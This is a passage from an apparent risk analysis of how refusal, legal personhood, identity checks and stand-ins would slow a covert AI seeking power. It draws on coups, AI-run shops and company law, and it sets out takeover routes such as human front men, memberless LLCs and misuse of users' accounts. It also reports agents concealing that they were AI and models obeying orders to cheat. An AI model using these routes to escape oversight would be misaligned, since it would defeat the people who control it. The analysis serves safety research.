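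Leaders who already hold office do much better. In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally seizes more power or stays in office, usually by attacking the parliament, the courts or an election. Writing in Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and found that more than four in five succeeded. Fewer than ten failed, including Yoon's, so the success rate is uncertain. Chin and Wright say that most failures happen when military and party elites defect, and that Yoon was very unusual in acting without the prior support of his own party's leaders.

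The difference between 50 and 80 percent fits Brecht's observation about signatures. Kapp needed an official to sign for his ten million marks, whereas a president has the authority to sign. But the data leave out many of the takeovers that meet the least resistance. Chin and Wright do not count cases in which a leader extends his term with the approval of the parliament and the courts, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia in 2017, because the procedure was constitutional.

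These rates are also subject to selection bias, since people seldom attempt a coup they expect to fail. Suppose a hundred groups of officers want to seize power. Ninety sound out a few colleagues, find no support and drop the idea, and of the ten that go ahead, five succeed. The dataset would show a success rate of 50 percent, although reluctant colleagues had stopped ninety groups. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies include some of these cases, but only those that somebody discovered.

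So friction probably stops far more takeovers than the 50 percent figure suggests, mostly before anyone acts. But those who do act usually have soldiers' support already, which an AI might not. A capable AI would presumably time an attempt at least as carefully as a general would. Friction would then mainly prevent or delay attempts, and an attempt that did happen would be more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen plan.

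### What makes refusal likely

The table compares the cases on four features that seem to matter. It leaves out the secondary orders in Seoul, such as the drone flights.

| Case | Was the illegality visible to implementers? | Did a rival authority object? | Could they confer? | Was the public watching? | How many refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch | Yes | Yes, the elected government | Yes, for days | Yes | Many |
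| Removing lawmakers in Seoul | Yes | Yes, parliament | Briefly, some with lawyers | Yes, live | Several in key posts |
| Great Leap Forward | No | No, after Peng's dismissal | At great risk | No | Few openly |
| Horizon | Rarely | Not until late | Yes, but few knew of the errors | Hardly, before 2009 | Few |
| Robodebt | Mainly to lawyers | A tribunal, without publicity | Yes | Yes, from 2017 | Few |
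| Józefów | They could see the killing | No | For a few minutes | No | About a dozen at first |

The six cases were hand-picked and the four features tend to occur together, so nobody can calculate how much each feature contributes. The exceptions are more helpful, because they show that neither visible wrongdoing nor publicity was enough by itself to stop an order from being carried out. At Józefów, every man could see what he was about to do, and nearly all of them stayed. In Australia, staff went on sending out Robodebt demands through almost three years of press reports.

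A rival authority looks like the strongest of the four. It lets people refuse by obeying somebody else, which is much easier than just disobeying. Brecht could name another chancellor, the cashier could ask for another signature, and Korean officers could expect parliament to vote. But the implementers have to know about the authority and accept it, and Carney's rulings reached hardly any of the staff they concerned. South Korean soldiers may soon have a clearer legal basis for refusing. Hwang reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026) that the defence ministry is considering rules that would let them object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them.

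Time to talk matters because people often don't know that others share their doubts. The seven lawyers in the counterintelligence command objected together, whereas sub-postmasters spent years thinking they were alone. Time doesn't help much if people never meet, or if each sees too little of the work to have doubts.

People are therefore much less likely to refuse instructions that look routine and legal and that split the work into small parts. Most steps in the takeover scenarios are like this, so analysts should give them a low chance of refusal on principle, even if the overall plan is monstrous. Refusal is much more likely at a step where somebody must visibly break the law, for instance by locking out a parliament or ignoring a court's order to switch a system off. An AI that gave such an order in its own name would, like Kapp, lack a signature that officials had to accept. If the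 order came from a lawful president who relied on the AI, officials would probably comply.

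## Measuring what AI agents have done through people so far

The leaders in these historical cases were all human, but AI agents now give people instructions too, so far mostly about selling everyday goods such as snacks, candles and coffee. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put them in charge of vending machines, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. A lot went wrong, and the reasons for the failures are more useful to an analyst than the number of them.

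Each failure belongs to one of three kinds. A *model error* is the agent's own mistake, such as ordering the wrong goods or forgetting a rule. *Missing capacity* means the agent lacks something it needs however well it plans, such as hands, a legal right or access to a website. *Human refusal or drift* means people decline to act, or do something other than what the agent asked. Only model error is sure to shrink as models improve. A better model may learn to work around the other two, but it will still have no hands, and its staff may still refuse requests or depart from them.

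### Vending machines

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, Claudius got a better model, a customer database, stock-keeping tools and payment links, and the project expanded to several cities. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

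Andon also set up a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in December 2025. Reporters there kept pressing the agent until it gave away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is the kind of cheating that Elkus complained is always missing from AI takeover stories.

A similar trick failed six months later. About 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break an Andon agent called Vendo, and one of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. Vendo rejected it, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is encouraging for Andon, but it was only one letter, and the journalists had a different target from the one in the newsroom. Vendo handled dozens of simultaneous requests less well. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made,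 and then ordered everything the night before the event. These false records came from the principal itself, whereas the usual concern is false reports from its staff.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. He called the store and the café messier, because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Andon has since started offering its software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

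### A store in San Francisco

Andon signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It asked an agent called Luna to turn the premises into a profitable business, and provided a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It also watches the shop through security cameras. The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web gives the version as Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) gives it as Opus 4.8.

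Luna described its job in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the market opened. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure of its strategy. It had a bank account, email and a phone system, but it had no body and couldn't open accounts on some websites, even with permission. It also mentioned suppliers who had stopped replying. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but the list of what it lacked is plausible.

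Luna hired people easily. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It didn't always mention that it was an AI unless applicants asked, because it thought saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants".

Luna's mistakes were often basic. The Next Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan. The day after the store opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. By September it had about $60,000 left, and its sales were far below the cost of running the model.

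John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers have to order from Luna by telephone, and Luna was offline. The clerk couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorized the clerk to do so. The two then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, but its payment links failed and its instructions contradicted one another. The mugs arrived broken. Better software might have prevented most of these problems, but a clerk with permission to take payment could have sold them the mugs in a minute.

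The clearest case of human drift comes from a clerk, Felix Carson, in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for things in the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up a coaster that is actually an electrical cover fixed to the floor. His disobedience probably helps the store, much like the informal fixes that Meyer and Rowan described. Carson calls Luna a "decent manager", and an employee in another report describes his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He probably had little reason to rebel, since he told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

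### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

On 14 August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which Andon believed was a first for an AI boss. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Star, which quotes the announcement, though some press accounts said the worker had missed them. Accounts also differ on whether the decision was Luna's own. Andon called it "one where we had to remind her to act".

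Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired this worker. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only 6 of the worker's 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of the case. On one of those 17 occasions, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. The worker also charged snacks to the company card, left the sales floor and ignored instructions.

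Andon's staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the worker was right for the job. Luna proposed a warning. It went through the whole record and recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks and a written warning. It offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the same order of events. The judgement was partly Luna's, but people started the process, supplied a decisive fact and carried out the dismissal.

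The worker's lateness was drift, and Luna's failure to detect it was a model error. Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. A better model wouldn't make anyone more punctual, but it could detect the pattern in a week and find somebody else. Better models can therefore reduce the damage from drift wherever the worker is easy to replace.

Andon tested this by giving seven models the same situation three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. More capable models generally did so more consistently, although one recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. In a separate test, the much older GPT-4o recommended dismissal in only 20 percent of runs. Dismissal isn't necessarily the right decision, so these figures are a better measure of firmness than of good management.

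The search for a replacement went less well. The models took the applicant's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience and recommended hiring in all 21 runs. When Andon reminded them of the previous employee's conduct, they recommended checking references first in 18 runs. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring again. Andon then insisted on at least one reference, and the applicant didn't get the job. All seven models made the same mistake at first, so this kind of error may take longer to disappear than bad ordering.

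Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the store's workers. It guarantees their pay and says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna once approved shifts on seven consecutive days, which may have broken California's labour rules. Andon would have been responsible for any violation.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon opened a café in Stockholm in April to see how an agent would cope with what Petersson calls "European bureaucracy" (*Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). The company again signed the lease, and it handed the premises to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona found a coffee bean supplier, set the menu prices, hired staff and applied for food permits (Business Today, 2026). The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained (*Meet Mona*, Daily Sabah).

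The programmer Simon Willison collected some of the mishaps. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It then bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see purchases such as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the experiment wasted the time of people who had never agreed to it. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct an order.

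Those outsiders are the most informative part of the experiment, because they had no stake in making it work. The Swedish police's online form for outdoor seating permits didn't require Mona to prove its identity. Mona's first application included its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Bowen's critique of the Oakland model concerns refusals like this one, which Mona could overcome with a new drawing and some time. Lichtenberg reports that the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Officials checked the paperwork, and nothing suggests that they were harder for an AI manager to deal with than for a careless human one.

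### Sorting the failures

Few failures at Andon's businesses come from missing capacity, because Andon supplies most of it: the lease, the bank account and the legal employer. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass less to work with, mainly email, social media and a payment card. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes about two weeks of Cass's activity. When Fry asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but couldn't get past the checks that keep bots out of online shops, and it ran up more than $100 in computing costs. It also opened an online mug shop without being told how. When Fry's team threatened to delete it unless it made a sale by morning, it wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and to the Science Museum in London, but sold nothing.

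| Agent | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom machine | Gave away its stock | Model error, which customers exploited | Probably |
| Vendo | Recorded purchases it hadn't made | Model error | Probably |
| Luna | Lost the staff rota | Model error | Probably |
| Luna | Couldn't let a clerk take payment while it was offline | Missing capacity | No, the clerk needs permission |
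| Luna | Suppliers stopped replying | Human refusal or drift | Partly, by finding other suppliers |
| Luna | Clerk ignored some instructions | Human refusal or drift | Partly, by giving more sensible ones |
| Luna | Worker came late to 17 shifts | Human drift, which a model error prolonged | The delay in noticing, yes |
| Mona | Ordered eggs for a café without a stove | Model error | Probably |
| Mona | Sent the police an invented sketch | Model error | Probably |
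| Cass | Couldn't pass a shop's bot checks | Missing capacity | Not reliably |
| Cass | Nobody bought a mug | Human refusal | Perhaps, with a better mug |

Most of the failures in the table are model errors. The table isn't a random sample, since Andon exists to find the mistakes of AI agents, and journalists would rather write about 999 toilet seat covers than about a supplier who doesn't answer emails. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that human stubbornness held these agents back. Nobody in it refused on principle, and the staff who ignored an instruction or came late did so for ordinary reasons. An analyst who lowered a risk estimate because Luna runs a shop badly would mostly be relying on model errors that may not last.

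### Strangers for hire

Agents that need somebody to run an errand can also hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Of the listings, 99 came through channels built for software, although people could use those channels too.

The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, but workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, or 2 percent. Posters had cancelled 50 listings and marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those 37 showed no filled places, so "completed" may often mean only that the poster closed the listing. One of the two researchers applied for a small social-media task, did what it asked and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. So the hold-up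 seems to have been on the hiring side, and hardly at all in people's willingness to work for an unknown client.

However, a marketplace can itself refuse listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tried them on the listings. The rules flagged 52 as likely abuse, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time. Adding it would require every listing to pass a check, which could matter more than any one worker's scruples.

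YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied a later snapshot, from 31 May. Of the 779 listings with a real task, posters had already cancelled 404. Nearly half of the listings required someone to act in the physical world. Posters asked for a photograph as evidence in 37 percent of listings and for proof of the worker's identity in 31 percent. YeckehZaare examined only what the listings requested, so the figures don't show how many people did the work or how well they did it. The market was also tiny, with a single listing on one rival site and none on another.

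It remains unclear how much of this hiring AI agents do themselves. Labels on the site attributed 87 percent of the 779 listings to humans, and its founder told Pérez Colomé that most come from humans "who run or use agents". But in the February data, all 99 listings that came through software channels were also labeled "human". The labels could therefore hide a lot of automated hiring, though people may also have posted many of the listings that came through software channels. In October an artist used the site to pay somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", though the artist had posted the job himself.

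### How fast model errors are shrinking

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well agents do paid work themselves, whereas the shops measure how well an agent gets things done through others. The index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for the company's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5.

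The best score on the index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so accounts of last spring's café go out of date quickly. By the autumn, better models were already available than the ones running Luna when it made its mistakes. The index still doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would run a shop well, because an agent can finish a freelance project without persuading a supplier to reply or noticing that a clerk is late. Andon's replays are closer to that kind of work, and their results are mixed. Newer models were generally firmer about the late worker, but every model tested would have hired the doubtful replacement.

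Errors such as lost rotas will probably fade within a few years, perhaps sooner, so they deserve almost no weight in an estimate that reaches into the 2030s. Gullibility deserves a little more. Petersson guesses that AI could run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five, and he thinks regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world will matter more than intelligence. If he is right, most of the friction left by then will come from those two sources, which better models don't remove.

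### From a café to a hidden AI

An AI that sought power in secret would work under very different conditions. Andon's staff know that their boss is an AI, their pay is safe, and nobody asks them to do anything they would mind doing. In Matland's terms, nearly all of Luna's and Mona's instructions are clear and cause little conflict, and people comply most readily with instructions of that kind. The trials therefore provide some evidence of how often people agree to routine requests, but almost none of how they would respond to a request that threatened them.

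These protected conditions also make it hard to see how much the agents depend on them. Andon reminded Luna of its own rules, tolerated losses of about $40,000 and took legal responsibility for the staff. A hidden AI would have no owner to support it this way unless it had deceived one. Its mistakes would also have to go unnoticed. The baristas found Mona's purchase of 6,000 napkins funny because everyone knew about the experiment, but people could start asking questions about an anonymous customer who kept making purchases like that.

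Secrecy has hardly been tested. Luna hired people without disclosing in its job advertisement that it was an AI, which suggests that a small omission of this kind does little to hinder hiring. Cass did much worse at keeping secrets. Fry pretended to be an engineer called George, whom the team had told Cass not to trust with anything sensitive, and talked the agent into publishing its own passwords. An agent that did this could hardly keep a plan hidden for long. But this too was a model error, and an AI capable of attempting a takeover would presumably be harder to fool. Public experiments would also miss any agent that had kept its purpose secret.

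For a persistent actor, the most important number in the earlier calculation was *d*, the chance that a refusal exposes and ends the plan. These trials can't measure it, because Luna and Mona had no plan to expose. Even a trial designed to measure *d* would need to be large. If 20 people refused a hidden AI's requests and none of those refusals led to exposure, *d* could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that *d* was below 2 percent, researchers would need about 150 refusals with no exposures, which would mean deceiving at least 150 people.

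## Checking the steps that need a legal person

Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's store and legally employs its staff because Luna can do neither. Only *legal persons* can own property, make binding contracts, sue or be sued. These include human beings, companies, partnerships, trusts and government agencies, but not software. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that a program is itself property, so it can't own anything or legally bind people to carry out its decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that no AI has yet received legal personhood.

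The data centre example avoided this problem by assuming that a company would own the building and sign the contracts. Without the company, the AI couldn't buy the site, borrow money, insure the building or employ technicians. It also couldn't sue a builder who took a deposit and disappeared.

### What software can do without being a person

An AI can still make deals for somebody else. Electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts on behalf of humans (*From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). Scholz (2018) warns that an American law on electronic transactions could make every contract formed by an algorithm count as properly formed. But the software isn't a party to the contract. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds an apparent consensus that an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, so the law treats it more like a tool. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot as if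 the software were a separate company, but a tribunal rejected the argument (*Law at the Speed of AI*).

LoPucki imagines a program that locks people's data and demands a ransom in cryptocurrency. It could commit the crime and collect the ransom without a legal identity, but it would have trouble spending the money. It couldn't rent a building, open a bank account or deal with legitimate businesses. It could pretend to be human, but that would require fraud, the false identity could always be discovered, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, is more optimistic about what software could do with cryptocurrency alone. That would work with sellers who accept cryptocurrency without checking who the buyer is, but few landowners or insurers do.

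The AI therefore needs a human or a company to stand in for it. A human stand-in would have a lot of power over the AI, because the legal owner of a building can sell it and keep the money. Critics of the AI headquarters scenario had a similar worry about front men.

### Companies that software controls

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, thinks American law already lets a program control a company without a human front man. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can run it almost as they like under a private contract. In Bayern's scheme, a founder creates an LLC, writes a contract that makes the company do whatever a program decides, and then leaves. The company keeps its legal rights, and nobody inside it can overrule the program.

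*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) objects that an LLC can't last without members. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and a model law that several states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) replies that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute and that the founder's contract can change the 90-day limit. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no time limit. A dissolved company also continues to exist while it settles its affairs, which can take years.

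If courts insisted on members, two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Bayern also imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, most of them strangers to one another, where every decision needs 990 votes. If 20 of them agree in advance to vote no, the other 980 can't change anything.

LoPucki considers such companies very dangerous and doubts that the memberless version is valid, but accepts that the pair would probably work. To test whether a Delaware corporation needs human directors, LoPucki registered one with an LLC as its manager and no board, and the state accepted the filing. This is weak evidence, because accepting a filing doesn't establish that the arrangement would survive a lawsuit.

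No court appears to have upheld a company that software controls without human members. Bayern's defence relies on statutes and the history of company law. The nearest cases concern decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that run shared projects through software and often vote with digital tokens. In one, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the court found that token holders could be liable under partnership law, according to ComplexDiscovery. The court looked for the people behind the software, which suggests that courts may be reluctant to accept an arrangement designed to have no people behind it.

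But a court might consider the question too late to matter. Bayern describes a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. It isn't clear what harm they could claim, or who should get the house. Until somebody sued, sellers and banks would treat the LLC like any other. They seldom see an LLC's internal contract, and a dishonest founder could name a false member.

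Bayern admits that an AI with a willing human or company behind it can already do most of this. LoPucki replies that removing the human still makes a difference, because a human controller may have scruples and fears prison. Bayern's scheme would also remove the front man who could keep the building for himself. An analyst who thinks a scenario would fail because its front man is unreliable should therefore give the scheme some weight, though it is untested.

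### Statutes that deny AI personhood

Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted laws against AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A common motive is the fear that companies would blame their AI to escape responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A proposed Kentucky law would state that AI can't shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

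These laws would hardly hinder an AI that acted through a company, because the company is the legal person. BillTrack50 notes that Oklahoma's bill explicitly leaves the legal status of existing corporations and partnerships unchanged. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also stop an AI from holding corporate office, but the AI could still give instructions to a human director. LoPucki describes an industry of directors for hire who do what the owner tells them, including two people who each sat on more than 4,000 boards.

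Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The company could own property and sue, but it couldn't be a bank. It would have a single owner, who would have to keep it adequately funded. It would also log its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend it, and the scheme would end after 30 months. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs a company leading the work with industry, so both have reasons to promote the idea.

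The plan was still a proposal in late November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Jenkins (2026) expects a bill in 2027. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in October the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. An AI with something to hide would be unlikely to apply, since the attorney general would sit on the admissions committee.

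### Identity checks and other people's accounts

Banks in most countries must find out who a new customer is and report suspicious payments. If the customer is a company, they usually also have to ask who owns and controls it. Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, generally ask for less, often just contact details and a working means of payment. They may ask more questions about a very large order.

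These checks identify the account holder, who may not be the one making the decisions. That difference matters more now that people let software make payments for them. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The user has already passed the bank's checks, so the Dot doesn't have to. In 2018 LoPucki listed online shopping among the things an algorithm couldn't do without its own legal identity, but the lack of one is no longer a serious obstacle to shopping online.

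Users still provide some protection. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that the price of a television has fallen and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users can also check their bank statements. Suppose an AI misused 10,000 people's accounts, and each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance of no reports would be about 1 in 22,000. But most people would probably just dispute the charge, so the reports would expose the AI only if someone connected them.

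Personal accounts also hold too little money to buy a data centre. A company that lets an AI handle its purchasing gives the AI access to far more, and strange orders are harder to spot among thousands of ordinary ones. For large purchases, the analyst should therefore ask which organizations let an AI spend money and who reviews what it buys. These questions matter much more than whether the AI could pass a bank's identity check.

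### Law that blocks and law that punishes

Some laws stop an act before it happens. Banks won't open an account for an unknown customer, and land registries won't record a sale without the right signatures. In Berlin in 1920, Kapp couldn't get ten million marks from the Reichsbank because he had no valid signature. Other laws, such as those on fraud, negligence and unpaid wages, are enforced only after somebody has broken them.

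It isn't always obvious whether a law blocks an act or is only a threat of punishment. The requirement for planning permission, for example, stops a building only if the contractor, the lender or the grid operator asks to see the permission. LoPucki mentions an anonymous LLC in Los Angeles that built a $100 million home in blatant violation of the building rules, which were only a threat of punishment for such an owner.

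Punishment deters an actor that has something to lose and expects to be caught before it is out of reach. Suppose a company could save $1 million by skipping a permit but would face a 30 percent chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $1.5 million, so the company applies for the permit. An AI that expected to be beyond anyone's control in 18 months would ignore the fine if the case was likely to take three years. Delays that long are realistic, since Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme ran for about four years.

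Nobody can imprison an AI, and it may not care about losing a company. In a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that companies run by AI would cost almost nothing to create. Their owners could split a business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused. LoPucki argues that if ten places each had a 90 percent chance of banning companies controlled by software, a program with a company in each could expect one to survive. One would survive on average, but if each place decided independently, there would still be a 35 percent chance that all ten would ban them.

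Punishing law works better on the people around the AI. A banker, lawyer or hired director can lose a career or go to prison, so they have reason to ask questions. The person who first set the AI up might escape punishment, because prosecutors would have to prove criminal intent. An investigation could also reveal the plan long before a court punished anyone. In the earlier calculation, blocking law lowers *s*, the chance that a try succeeds, while punishing law mainly raises *d*, the chance that a failure ends the plan.

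### Which legal steps would slow a covert AI

The table compares an AI that works openly for an owner with one that hides its purpose.

| Legal step | When the law takes effect | Open AI with an owner | Covert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a company | Before, with few questions | Hardly slowed | Hardly slowed |
| Opening a bank account | Before | Slowed a little | Stopped, unless a person or company stands in for it |
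| Buying land | Before | Slowed by paperwork | Needs an owner on record, whom investigators can question |
| Getting planning permission | Before, if others ask to see it | Slowed by months | Slowed as much, and leaves a public file |
| Buying small things online | Rarely | Hardly slowed | Hardly slowed, if it can use somebody's account |
| Following employment rules | Mostly afterwards | Slowed by the work of complying | Can ignore them until someone complains |
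| Suing a supplier | Before, since a court must know who is suing | Slowed, but protected | Risks exposure, so it may have to accept being cheated |

A covert AI could get past most of the steps that would otherwise stop it by having a person or company sign for it, so these steps tend to succeed or fail together, like the approvals that followed the mayor's lead. Suppose that eight steps need a legal person and that the AI has an 80 percent chance of finding and keeping a suitable stand-in. If the stand-in is the only difficulty, the chance of passing all eight is 80 percent, not the 17 percent it would be if the steps were independent. But an AI that loses its only stand-in loses the land, the bank account and the contracts at once.

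How much the need for a legal person slows an AI depends on the scenario. In AI 2027, Agent-4 works inside a company that already owns the computers and employs the staff, so this need barely slows it. In the AI headquarters scenario, the AIs have to find people who will own the site on paper and stay loyal for years, which is a real obstacle.

Requirements for logs, disclosure and minimum funding, like those in Delaware's proposal, would directly burden only AIs that obey them. But they could make a covert AI easier to catch. If every company run by AI had to register, a bank or supplier that discovered it was dealing with an unregistered one would have a reason to report it.

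## Judging which human steps could be removed

A human step is an obstacle only while a plan depends on it. Published analyses describe four ways around such steps, each of which would remove different obstacles: AI systems could do the implementers' work, a person in high office could give the orders, an AI could reach its goal almost entirely online, or institutions could voluntarily hand over authority.

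### Replacing the implementers

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Once AI systems and robots could do these jobs as well as people, leaders could staff an army or a ministry with systems that obeyed only them. They wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

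Armed forces have good reasons not to buy such robots, and Forethought expects them to be careful. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can plausibly ask for systems that follow the commander's orders. It is also hard to specify in advance what a robot should do when a president and a parliament disagree about the law. A threat of war could rush the decision to buy. The plotters in these scenarios are human, but Forethought thinks that if their AI systems secretly had other aims, the coup might still succeed at first, before the systems seized power for themselves.

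In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that would break the law for its principal. They expect a government staffed largely by AI henchmen to be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

The best measurements of this difference come from experiments with very small stakes. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money, and the instructions could ask for honesty or cheating. Another 975 people acted as agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to language models. Nearly all the human and AI agents complied when told to be honest. When told to cheat as much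 as possible, the models mostly complied, while many people reported the true rolls and gave up the money.

A second experiment taxed earnings and gave the proceeds to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully. The models obeyed about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task.

Suppose a plan needs one dishonest act from each of twelve people, and each has a 40 percent chance of obeying. All twelve would obey about once in 60,000 attempts. If models that obey 95 percent of the time replaced the people, the chance that all twelve obey would be 54 percent, but at the 60 percent rate from the tax task it would be 0.2 percent. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but decisions by copies of one model are not. Twelve copies that receive similar requests would tend to all obey or all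 refuse, so the chance that all twelve obey could be nearly as high as the chance that one does.

The four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and cheating at dice for a few cents is very different from arresting a member of parliament. Warnings could also make the models less obedient. Köbis and colleagues tried six kinds, and the most effective was a line at the end of the principal's instructions that explicitly forbade the particular act. A dishonest principal is unlikely to add such a line, so someone else would have to build the refusal into the model.

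O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would be loyal to its principal only within the law. Current models can read statutes in ordinary language, so nobody would need to translate the law into code first. The proposal matters most in government, where immunity rules often prevent people from holding officials and the state to account afterwards. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call for governments to verify that agents obey the law before giving them official power.

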